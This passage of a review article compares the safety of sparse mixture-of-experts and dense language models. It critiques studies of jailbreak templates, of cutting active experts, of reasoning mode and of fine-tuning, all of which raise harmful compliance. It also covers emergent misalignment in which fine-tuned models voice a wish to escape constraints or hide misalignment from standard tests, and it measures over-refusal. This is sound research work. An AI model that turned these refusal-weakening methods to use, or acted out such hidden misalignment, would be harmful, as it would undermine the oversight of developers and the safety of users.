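The last match is the weakest. LLaMA-MoE was made by splitting the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-2-7B, a dense model, into experts and then continuing its pretraining. It therefore inherited much of what a 7-billion-parameter model had learned, while the dense model it is compared with was trained separately and is less than half that size. The natural control would have been LLaMA-2-7B itself, ideally with the same extra pretraining.

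For the safety tests, Chen and colleagues used only the MoLM and LLaMA-MoE families. They tuned every model on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers, after removing safety-related examples. They then gave the models 412 harmful or controversial prompts and scored the replies in three ways. A reward model rated harmfulness from 0 to 4, Llama Guard classified replies as safe or unsafe to give the share that were unsafe, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave a risk score from 0 to 1.

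The sparse models were about as safe as the dense ones. The clearest advantage for a sparse model was in the smallest pair, MoLM-350M and Pythia-410M. But the tuning data contained no refusals, so the test shows how models behave with almost no safety training, which is not how developers release them.

In a second experiment, closer to normal practice, Chen and colleagues added 500 examples of harmful requests with refusals to the tuning data. Harmfulness fell in both architectures, but more in the sparse models and most in LLaMA-MoE. This suggests that sparse models learn to refuse at least as readily as dense ones. However, LLaMA-MoE may have learned faster because it was derived from a larger model. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the models began to refuse harmless requests.

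### More facts, more false beliefs

Chen and colleagues also tested the tuned models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions on subjects about which many people hold false beliefs. TruthfulQA has several scoring methods. In the table, "best answer" is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability, and "true answers" is the share of probability it gives to all the true options.

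| Model | Architecture | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA, best answer | TruthfulQA, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Dense | 1.8% | 23.4% | 38.9% |
| MoLM-350M | Sparse | 3.7% | 21.5% | 37.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Dense | 3.0% | 22.2% | 38.1% |
| MoLM-700M, four experts per token | Sparse | 5.5% | 22.3% | 37.8% |
| MoLM-700M, two experts per token | Sparse | 7.0% | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Dense | 16.1% | 23.1% | 35.6% |
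| LLaMA-MoE-3B | Sparse | 17.1% | 25.1% | 38.4% |
| LLaMA-MoE-3.5B, two experts per token | Sparse | 19.3% | 23.1% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-MoE-3.5B, four experts per token | Sparse | 19.9% | 24.2% | 37.4% |

Every sparse model recalled more facts than its dense partner, as expected from the link between recall and total parameters. The MoLM models mostly did worse on TruthfulQA, while the LLaMA-MoE models had mixed results.

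Both patterns could come from sparse models' extra storage. Larger models often do worse on TruthfulQA (inverse scaling), apparently because they have learned popular misconceptions along with facts. Of the two dense Pythia models, for example, the smaller one scores higher. If a sparse model stores as much as a larger dense model, it should have learned more facts and more falsehoods than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. It would then look less truthful in that comparison, even if a dense model that stored the same information would do no better.

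Changing the decoding method can also reverse the deficit. Chen and colleagues tried a method that favours answers whose probability rises from the model's earlier layers to its final predictions. This raised the "true answers" score by roughly 20 points in both architectures. Sparse models had beaten their dense partners on this score in two of the six comparisons, and with the new method they did so in five. The original gap was one to three points and depends on the decoding method, so it is weak evidence about architecture.

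### Do the gains on misleading inputs exceed what size explains?

The study's boldest claim is that sparse models are more robust to misleading inputs, and that their larger total size can't fully explain why. To test the first part, the team trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The ordinary test of this skill is SNLI, and people wrote a harder one, ANLI, specifically to fool strong models. The team also trained models to judge whether film reviews were positive, then tested them on ten rewritten versions of the reviews, in styles such as tweets and Shakespearean English.

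The gain of each sparse model over its dense partner, in percentage points, was:

| Pair | SNLI (ordinary) | ANLI (adversarial) | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-base and T5-base | +1.01 | +2.10 | +0.70 | +1.45 |
| MoLM-350M and Pythia-410M | +1.26 | +2.62 | +2.00 | +2.38 |
| LLaMA-MoE-3B and OpenLLaMA-3B | +0.19 | +1.95 | −0.20 | +0.25 |

Chen and colleagues report average gains of 2.41 points on adversarial inputs and 1.92 on rewritten ones, but the gains in the table average about 2.2 on ANLI and 1.4 on rewritten reviews. The 1.92 figure is the average for the first two pairs and leaves out LLaMA-MoE, which barely gained.

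The argument about size is that if extra parameters simply made a model better at everything, the gains would be about equal across tests, whereas they are larger on the harder ones. But the models already get around 90% of SNLI right and only about half of ANLI, so they have much more room to improve on ANLI. Switch-base made 10% fewer errors than T5-base on SNLI and 4% fewer on ANLI. The figures for MoLM are 10% and 5%. By this measure of relative error reduction, two of the three pairs gained more on the ordinary test, SNLI, and only LLaMA-MoE gained more on the adversarial one, ANLI.

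A pair of models that the team treated as secondary supports the claim better. After training on SNLI alone, MoLM-350M and the larger Pythia-1.4B score almost the same on SNLI, at 90.4% and 90.1%. On a version of SNLI without superficial clues to the answer, MoLM-350M leads by 81.2% to 78.3%. It also does slightly better on the rewritten reviews (89.4% against 89.0%) despite doing slightly worse on the originals (94.4% against 95.1%). This is close to a comparison at matched capability, and the sparse model does better.

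This is still only one pair of models, from two developers, and MoLM is also unusual in that its attention layers are sparse as well. The study can't rule out total size as the explanation, because it includes no dense model with the same total parameters as any of the sparse ones.

Further tests in the same study, covering inference, sentiment and toxic language, are less favourable to MoLM-350M. Its lead over Pythia-410M was smaller on unfamiliar data than on familiar data for two of the three tasks. Raising the weight of the load-balancing penalty from zero to 0.001 lifted MoLM-350M's accuracy on unfamiliar inference questions from 45.2% to 47.3%. Pythia-410M scored 46.5%, so this setting determined which model looked more robust on these questions.

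### Sparse models differ widely among themselves

*Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that compares MoE designs with one another. Its safety tests cover two sparse models, OLMoE and DeepSeek MoE, and no dense ones. The team fine-tuned both models on LIMA, a small set of carefully written instructions and answers. They froze the router, the experts or neither in each half of the training, and tried all nine combinations.

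After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama Guard classified OLMoE's replies to 57% of malicious instructions as unsafe, and none of DeepSeek MoE's. Across different schedules for updating the routers and experts, OLMoE's rate ranged only from 52% to 60%, and DeepSeek MoE's from 0% to 3%. The gap between the two sparse models was therefore many times larger than the effect of the schedule.

The choice of scorer mattered too. On the same malicious instructions, OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two models almost equal risk scores, 0.27 for OLMoE and 0.29 for DeepSeek MoE. Moderation tools may react to harmful words in a reply even if the reply gives no real help. Comparing a sparse and a dense model with only one automatic scorer could easily give the wrong answer.

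### Changing the number of active experts

An MoE's active size is easy to reduce after training by running the model with fewer experts per token. Some operators do this to speed up replies. It also allows a direct test of how active size affects behaviour, because the stored weights, training data and post-training stay the same.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, ran this test on nine MoEs. They gave each model 472 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published templates that discourage refusal. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. With about two thirds of the usual experts, the harmful-response rates for the seven main models, using one of the templates for the adversarial version, were:

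| Model | Experts per token | Plain requests | Adversarial requests | Weights rescaled to a fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 7.6% → 7.6% | 46.6% → 65.0% | No |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 3.4% → 2.8% | 24.2% → 33.7% | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 12.3% → 15.7% | 43.6% → 50.2% | No |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 8.7% → 9.5% | 41.7% → 42.6% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 → 3 | 1.7% → 1.1% | 6.6% → 5.9% | Yes |
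| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 1.3% → 1.3% | 10.0% → 5.7% | Yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 37.3% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 81.6% | Yes |

Of the seven adversarial rates, three rose clearly, two fell and two hardly moved, which suggests that using fewer parameters per token doesn't always weaken refusal. Rerunning an unchanged model changed its rate by up to 2.75 points, so the smallest changes may be noise.

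The last column suggests why. In the made-up layer with experts A to D, a softmax over all four scores gives C a weight of 0.62 and A a weight of 0.23. If the software drops A and leaves C's weight unchanged, the total falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the layer contributes less to the model's calculations. Other models rescale the remaining weights, so C's weight would rise to 1 and the total would stay at 1. The adversarial rate rose significantly for at least one reduced number of experts in all five models that don't rescale, including two that the team added later. Among the four that do, it rose significantly only in Qwen3-30B-A3B, when it used two experts.

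The team then tested the effects of smaller weights and fewer experts separately in the three models whose rates had risen. Shrinking the weights while keeping every expert raised harmful responses in all three, but removing experts while restoring the total weight raised them only in Qwen1.5-MoE. The likely cause in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite is therefore the weaker output of the expert layers rather than the smaller number of active parameters. The test also runs each model under conditions it wasn't trained for, so a model trained from the start with fewer active experts might still refuse harmful requests well.

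The scores can be hard to interpret, as Qwen3-30B-A3B shows. Reducing its active experts from eight to four cuts its active parameters from 3.3 billion to about 2.4 billion and lowers its adversarial harmful-response rate from 10.0% to 3.2%. With two experts, the rate jumps to 34.8%, but nearly half of the replies newly judged harmful are broken, repetitive text. A second automatic judge recorded a fall of 4.7 points at the same setting. The jump therefore reflects degraded output and unreliable judging more than a greater tendency to comply with harmful requests.

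The result for Qwen1.5-MoE is more reliable. Two raters who did not know which setting produced each reply found that clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points. Llama Guard found a rise of 18.4 points, but that figure includes many partial answers. At these reduced settings, MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points in the models with accuracy results. So two versions of one sparse model, with the same stored weights, can have nearly equal capability but very different resistance to adversarial requests.

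Most of the damage occurs at the start of a reply. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that turned harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then fewer, the adversarial rates of the three affected models returned to within 1.3 points of normal. Anyone testing a sparse model for safety should therefore record how many experts it runs and test it with the settings that users will get.

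### A sparse and a dense Qwen3

In *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment", 2026), Fang compared released models from a single family and found that the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-4B both refused every plainly worded harmful request, but that the sparse model resisted adversarial prompts better.

This result does not show an advantage at matched capability, because the dense model matches the sparse one only in active parameters. The test also used only 50 harmful requests and detected refusals by searching for key phrases.

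Another problem is that Fang ran the sparse model with 4-bit weights and the dense one with 16-bit weights. Fang suggests this may have understated the sparse model's robustness. In *SafeStart*, however, a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE gave 8.5 points fewer harmful responses to adversarial requests than the 16-bit version, even though it was slightly less accurate on ordinary tests. *SafeStart* used a different model and compression method, but its result shows that lower-precision weights can make a model look safer.

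### What a low harmful-response rate can mean

A more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request when the wording hides its purpose. If so, Qwen3-30B-A3B would resist adversarial prompts better than Qwen3-4B for the same reason that a larger dense model would. But greater capability can also make a model's compliance more harmful. A weak model may try to help and produce something useless, which a strict judge counts as harmless, while a stronger model that complies just as often gives dangerous answers. Researchers should therefore count failed attempts to help separately from refusals.

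A model can also get a low rate by refusing too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sparse model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while a dense model refuses 85% and 8%. The sparse model answers a third as many harmful requests, but it isn't better at telling the two kinds apart. A standard measure of this ability is

$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate, harmful}) - z(\text{refusal rate, harmless})$$

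where $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sparse model's $d'$ is 2.17 and the dense model's is 2.44. The dense model distinguishes better and is simply more willing to answer.

A similar shift happened in Qwen1.5-MoE when it ran with fewer experts. Its refusals of safe prompts, on a test designed to catch overcautious models, fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, while its harmful responses to adversarial requests rose. At least part of the change was therefore a general drop in refusals. Fang checked for overcaution, and both Qwen3 models refused 2% of harmless requests. But those requests were plainly worded, so the sparse model might also have refused harmless requests in adversarial form.

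Post-training is probably the largest influence. The seven sparse models in the table of active experts gave harmful replies to between 1.3% and 37.3% of plain requests when running normally, although most of them use about 3 billion parameters per token. The version of OLMoE that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned on LIMA gave unsafe replies to 57% of malicious instructions, while the developer's instruction-tuned release answered only 3.4% of the plain requests in *SafeStart*. The requests differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap between two versions of the same architecture.

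A fairer test would give Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-14B the same harmful and harmless requests, in plain and adversarial form, at the same precision, and would run each model with reasoning on and with it off. It would also need many more requests than most of these studies used. If the models' true rates of harmful responses were 10% and 7%, a test would need about 1,350 harmful requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if the models tended to fail on the same requests.

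## Do reasoning and fine-tuning weaken alignment less in sparse models?

A model that refuses a harmful request may comply once a user turns on its reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thinking before answering. It may also comply after a developer fine-tunes it, even on harmless data. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) tested both changes on sparse and dense models and concluded that fine-tuning on mathematics weakened alignment less in the sparse ones. Other researchers have tested whether fine-tuning sparse models on bad examples causes emergent misalignment, and their results conflict.

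### Reasoning on and off in Qwen3

Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off without changing any weights. Yan and colleagues gave three dense Qwen3 models and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, which cover subjects such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the team counted a score of 3 or more as harmful compliance. They also measured accuracy in mathematics:

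| Model | Harmful compliance, reasoning off | Harmful compliance, reasoning on | Rise in points | Maths accuracy, off | Maths accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 15.39% | 22.94% | 7.55 | 8.33% | 35.09% |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 9.76% | 15.72% | 5.96 | 15.00% | 43.14% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 7.63% | 23.12% | 15.49 | 11.67% | 42.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (sparse) | 7.41% | 14.10% | 6.69 | 41.67% | 42.11% |

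With reasoning on, the sparse model complied least often, but the size of the gap depends on which dense model it is compared with. Its compliance rate was 8.8 percentage points lower than that of Qwen3-4B, which has about the same number of active parameters, and 9.0 points lower than that of Qwen3-32B, which has about the same number in total. It was only 1.6 points lower than that of Qwen3-8B, which has almost the same maths accuracy. That difference is about five requests out of 300, and a gap of less than about six points could plausibly be due to chance.

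The rise in the rate when reasoning is turned on is a better measure of how much reasoning weakens alignment, and by this measure the sparse model does no better than Qwen3-8B. The same is true on two other sets of harmful requests. On HarmBench, the rate rose by 4.8 points for the sparse model and 4.5 for Qwen3-8B, and on AgentHarm it rose by 3.8 points for both. The sparse model had the lowest rates of the four models on both sets with reasoning on, but Qwen3-32B had lower rates with reasoning off.

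The maths scores are also odd, because turning reasoning off lowered the dense models' scores by 27 to 31 points but the sparse model's by only 0.4. Perhaps the sparse model wrote out its working in the answer instead, or the team ran it with different settings. Either way, no dense model in the table matches its maths score with reasoning off.

Even the match with reasoning on is less close than it appears, because some problems seem to be missing from those scores. Each score with reasoning off corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 60, the number of problems in the harder of the team's two maths tests. Qwen3-8B's 43.14% with reasoning on does not, but it does correspond to 22 out of 51.

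*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) independently found a similar pattern, using different requests, from SorryBench, and a different judge. A response counted as unsafe if either its reasoning or its final answer was harmful. With reasoning on, the unsafe rate was 15.4% for the sparse model (up 9.0 percentage points from reasoning off), 15.6% for Qwen3-8B (up 6.8) and 21.9% for Qwen3-32B (up 14.9). After testing 32 models, Li and colleagues concluded that the effect of the MoE architecture on safety remains unclear.

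In both studies, reasoning weakened alignment far more in Qwen3-32B than in the other models. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also found this with 2,000 harmful queries, where reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by 6.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.3 for Qwen3-14B and 10.6 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is the only one of these models that the Qwen Team didn't distil from a larger one, so post-training may explain why it differs. If so, the sparse model's large lead over Qwen3-32B, its closest match in total parameters, is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity.

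Qwen3-14B, probably the best dense match for the sparse model in capability, had the smallest rise of the three, but Yan and colleagues didn't test it. If its rise on HEx-PHI were also about half of Qwen3-8B's, reasoning would weaken the sparse model's alignment more than Qwen3-14B's.

Reasoning affects safety differently across tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that it raised the rate of unsafe answers in four dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that it made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but made the large sparse one, with 235 billion parameters, riskier, so sparsity doesn't reliably prevent reasoning from weakening safety.

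### Habits of low-effort reasoning

Yan and colleagues think that reasoning gives a model more chances to justify helping. In one example, a user asked for a tutorial on a risky way to trade GameStop shares with borrowed money. Qwen3-4B refused with reasoning off, but started working out how to provide the tutorial with reasoning on.

The team found three habits in this kind of reasoning: confirming a first idea without checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and settling for following only part of the instructions. To test their effect, they inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning or reply that encouraged or discouraged one habit. They did this for eight models in four pairs:

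- Qwen3-4B and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B
- Phi-3.5-mini and the sparse Phi-3.5-MoE
- Mistral-7B and the sparse Mixtral 8x7B
- OLMo2-1B and the sparse OLMoE

The team tried to match each pair on training data, release date and active parameters (those used for each token), among other things. But Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral have nearly twice as many active parameters as their dense counterparts.

Encouraging a habit rather than discouraging it raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.1 points in the dense models and 7.9 in the sparse ones. The sparse model had the smaller rise in 10 of the 12 comparisons (four model pairs, each tested on three habits). This is some of the study's better evidence in favour of sparse models, although none of the pairs is matched on capability.

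### Fine-tuning on mathematics

The team then fine-tuned all eight models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose short sides have length $r$. The team set $r$ to 32 and the scaling constant $\alpha$ to 64. One of Mixtral's expert matrices has about 59 million weights, while the $B$ and $A$ for that matrix have about 590,000 together.

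Three of the training sets were plain mathematics: MATH401 (bare sums), MATH500 (assorted problems) and GSM8K (school word problems). The other two were versions of GSM8K with longer written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini had edited one version to remove the low-effort habits and the other to add them, without making the answers wrong. Harmful compliance on HEx-PHI changed by the following number of percentage points:

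| Model | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K | Habits removed | Habits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | +12.17 | +10.45 | +8.70 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (sparse) | −0.41 | −2.38 | −0.05 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (dense) | +1.46 | −0.55 | +5.75 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (sparse) | 0.00 | +0.97 | +0.67 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
| Mistral-7B (dense) | −2.61 | +2.49 | +11.28 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
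| Mixtral 8x7B (sparse) | +3.98 | +4.80 | +14.18 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMo2-1B (dense) | −4.70 | −3.73 | +0.29 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| OLMoE (sparse) | −2.40 | −4.42 | −0.42 | −0.72 | +4.63 |

Yan and colleagues conclude from the plain maths sets that MoEs are less vulnerable. On average they are, for all three sets. With the low-effort habits added, however, the sparse average is worse, at about 17 points against 13, and the pairs split two and two. With only four pairs, one unusual pair can decide an average, so it is worth leaving some out:

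| Pairs included | Architecture | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K | Habits removed | Habits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Dense | +1.6 | +2.2 | +6.5 | −2.8 | +12.8 |
| All four | Sparse | +0.3 | −0.3 | +3.6 | +6.4 | +16.9 |
| Without the Mistral pair | Dense | +3.0 | +2.1 | +4.9 | −3.8 | +14.6 |
| Without the Mistral pair | Sparse | −0.9 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −1.1 | +10.5 |
| Without the Qwen3 pair | Dense | −2.0 | −0.6 | +5.8 | −1.8 | +9.7 |
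| Without the Qwen3 pair | Sparse | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.8 | +9.3 | +15.5 |

The sparse models look worse on the low-effort data only because of Mixtral. Without the Mistral pair, the sparse average is about four points better than the dense one. But the sparse advantage on plain maths depends just as heavily on the Qwen3 pair. Without that pair, the sparse models do slightly worse on MATH401 and MATH500 and lead by only one point on GSM8K.

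Mixtral seems to lose alignment after almost any fine-tuning. The team also fine-tuned it on a version of GSM8K that required no reasoning, only copying a fact from the problem, such as what Natalia sold to her friends. This raised Mixtral's harmful compliance by 13.3 points, compared with 16.6 for ordinary GSM8K (14.2 in the main results). So most of the increase came from something other than learning to reason.

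Subtracting the effect of copying from the effect of ordinary GSM8K leaves an estimate of the damage from reasoning itself:

| Pair | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +10.9 | +3.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | +6.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral | +4.1 | +3.3 |
| OLMo | +5.1 | +4.0 |

The sparse model does better in every pair, which supports the team's conclusion more strongly than their averages do. A similar subtraction for the low-effort data, using the version with the habits removed, favours the sparse model in three of the four pairs. But three of the gaps in the table are only about a point, or three requests out of 300, so most of the evidence again comes from the Qwen3 pair. The team also ran the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with different software from the other models, which can shift safety scores by several points.

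If the advantage is real, it could be because different experts handle safety and mathematics, or because the sparse models learned less. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B trains on a sixteenth of the tokens on average, while a dense layer trains on them all. A fair test would therefore train both models in a pair until they had improved equally at mathematics. It would also include a dense model of equal capability, since the team did not fine-tune Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B.

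### Three sparse models and no dense one

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, which gave violent and power-seeking answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes fine-tuning Mixtral 8x7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models showed less emergent misalignment, and the paper suggests that sparsity could help contain it.

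The experiment compares three sparse models with one another and has no dense control, so it can't show that any of them resists better than a dense model would.

Three models are also too few to establish the trend. If sparsity had no effect, the models would still fall in the predicted order one time in six. A correlation across three points must exceed about 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level.

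Other differences between the models follow the same order. Mixtral, the least sparse of the three, also has by far the most active parameters. It is well over a year older than the other two and comes from a different developer with its own post-training. Each expert also receives a smaller share of the training text, on average, as sparsity rises, so the sparser models may have learned the bad behaviour less well.

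Yan and colleagues measured harmful compliance rather than emergent misalignment, but their results on low-effort data don't show a steady trend with sparsity either. Mixtral, the least sparse model, did worst, followed by Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest.

### The affected models that are sparse

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran a much larger study. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code as a control. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code, so a positive number means that the insecure code reduced alignment more than the secure code did. For nearly every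 model, they repeated the training with a second random seed.

The effects are below, with each sparse model's active parameters added:

| Model | Architecture | Total parameters | Active parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Sparse | 671 billion | 37 billion | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Sparse | 671 billion | 37 billion | +1.34 | +2.29 |
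| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | 235 billion | 22 billion | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sparse | 117 billion | 5 billion | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 billion | 70 billion | +0.99 | +2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70 billion | 70 billion | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | 30 billion | 3 billion | +0.34 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Sparse | 30 billion | 3 billion | +0.29 | +0.24 |
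| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | 21 billion | 4 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8 billion | 8 billion | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 8 billion | 8 billion | +0.07 | No result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4 billion | 4 billion | −0.28 | +0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both sparse, showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, so sparsity doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that size matters more than architecture, because they found a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect.

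The study measured the size of sparse models by total parameters, because all the weights might influence fine-tuning. This choice greatly affects how misalignment appears to relate to size. Consistent misalignment appears only in models with more than 200 billion total parameters, but the two affected models have just 37 and 22 billion active parameters. That is fewer than the two dense Llama models with 70 billion, neither of which was consistently misaligned.

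Across the 12 open models, with size on a logarithmic scale, the correlation is about 0.74 using total parameters and 0.58 using active parameters. The published figure isn't directly comparable because it includes GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Total parameters fit better, but 12 models are too few to settle which count is right. Every open model above 200 billion parameters is sparse, so the study can't separate the effects of size and sparsity in that range.

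It does include one useful pair, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the sparse Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which come from the same family and have similar numbers of active parameters. Neither showed a significant effect with either seed, so there is no sign that sparsity made a difference, though there was also almost no misalignment for sparsity to reduce.

The length of training matters too. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of the 40 training steps, but it became significantly misaligned only later. A sparse model that learns more slowly than a dense one could therefore look safer after the same number of steps and become just as misaligned after more.

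Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, and all of them became significantly misaligned. A small model that resists misalignment from insecure code may therefore have no general resistance to it.

### Optimisers and hybrid models

In a 2026 study, Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney fine-tuned 12 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 270 million and 235 billion parameters. All the models above 1 billion parameters had roughly the same rate of misalignment, with no systematic effect of size or family. Jason describes the results in a LessWrong post.

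The post doesn't explain whether the team measured the size of sparse models by total or active parameters. The largest model is presumably Qwen3-235B-A22B, in which case 235 billion is its total. But if the rate really is flat, it is flat by either count, and at least one large sparse model had about the same rate as much smaller dense ones. That would be mild evidence against any effect of architecture.

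The optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, did matter. In the team's main tests, on four sizes of Qwen3, the misalignment rate was seven times as high with the worst optimiser as with the best. Learning rate and batch size seemed to matter only through their effect on the final training loss, but optimisers produced different misalignment rates even when the loss was equal. Two studies that fine-tune different models with different training settings could therefore easily reach different conclusions about the effect of size or sparsity.

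Dense models fine-tuned in the same way vary widely in how much their behaviour worsens. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open dense models on 13 datasets. They measured the average shift towards eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible. The results ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to size. A sparse model could therefore fall almost anywhere in that range even if sparsity had no effect.

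The result for Qwen3.8-27B also helps explain a low misalignment rate found in a sparse model. At a hackathon in January 2026, a team fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They tested the model at many points during training, with 1,200 answers each time. The misalignment rate never exceeded 0.6%, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o in the original work.

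The hackathon team suggested that the router had confined the damage to experts that handle code. But Nemotron is also a hybrid model, in which many layers replace attention with Mamba, a state-space method that keeps a running summary of the text. Qwen3.8-27B is a similar hybrid, and it barely changed even though it is dense.

Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had a limited effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left the state-space parts of 48 of the 64 layers untouched. This can't fully explain the Nemotron result, because the hackathon team also trained all of that model's weights and still found almost nothing. The team trained each version only once, had no dense model for comparison, and checked most of the results by searching for keywords and reading answers by hand. With only one model, it makes no difference how size is counted, and the test can't separate the effect of the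 experts from that of the state-space layers or NVIDIA's post-training.

A rate near zero can also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked well aligned in standard tests, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. The misalignment appeared when the instructions resembled the coding data. The same study found this effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, which is sparse. Nemotron may have shown a faint version of it. After full training on insecure code, it occasionally expressed a wish to be free from constraints, and eight of the nine such answers were in JSON, which looks like code.

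### What would reconcile the results

The workshop paper's results are compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's. The workshop paper compared sparse models with at most 47 billion total parameters, while the sparse models that were consistently affected in Schreiber and Goldstein's study have at least 235 billion. Emergent misalignment could grow with total size and still vary among small sparse models for other reasons. Schreiber and Goldstein do conflict with Jason over size, since they found that emergent misalignment correlates with it and Jason found no trend. Differences in optimiser, training data and when training stopped could all have contributed to this conflict, as could Schreiber and Goldstein's measure, which subtracted the effect of secure code.

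One experiment could address most of this. A team would fine-tune Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-4B, 14B and 32B on bad medical advice, with good medical advice as a control. Bad medical advice is more likely than insecure code to affect models of this size. The team would use the same optimiser throughout and at least three seeds. They would compare the models when they had learned the bad advice equally well, rather than after equal numbers of steps, and test each model with and without cues from the training data.

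If total parameters determine how vulnerable a model is, the sparse model should behave like Qwen3-32B. If active parameters do, it should behave like Qwen3-4B. If sparsity itself protects against misalignment, the sparse model should become less misaligned than all three dense models.

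## Can routing and expert specialisation explain a difference?

Only sparse models have routers and alternative experts, so any effect of sparsity on safety should come from one of these or from the experts' extra weights. Earlier sections raised four possible mechanisms. Refusal may be concentrated in a few experts, so that the model answers harmful requests that aren't routed to them. Different experts may hold different skills, such as code and conversation, which would limit the damage from narrow fine-tuning. The extra weights may hold more knowledge. Or routing may be unstable, because a small change in a token's vector can change which experts process it.

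Concentration and separation both depend on how experts divide the work, and researchers disagree about that.

### What experts specialise in

Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, which are the entries of its intermediate vector just before the last matrix multiplication. In dense models, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

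In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether neurons inside experts are more dedicated to single features than neurons in dense models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations to detect features of a token, such as whether it is a verb or sits inside a fraction. Each probe used only the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with the feature and tokens without it. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron is nearly dedicated to the feature. The study covered six sparse and six dense models and 58 features of grammar, LaTeX, code and plain text.

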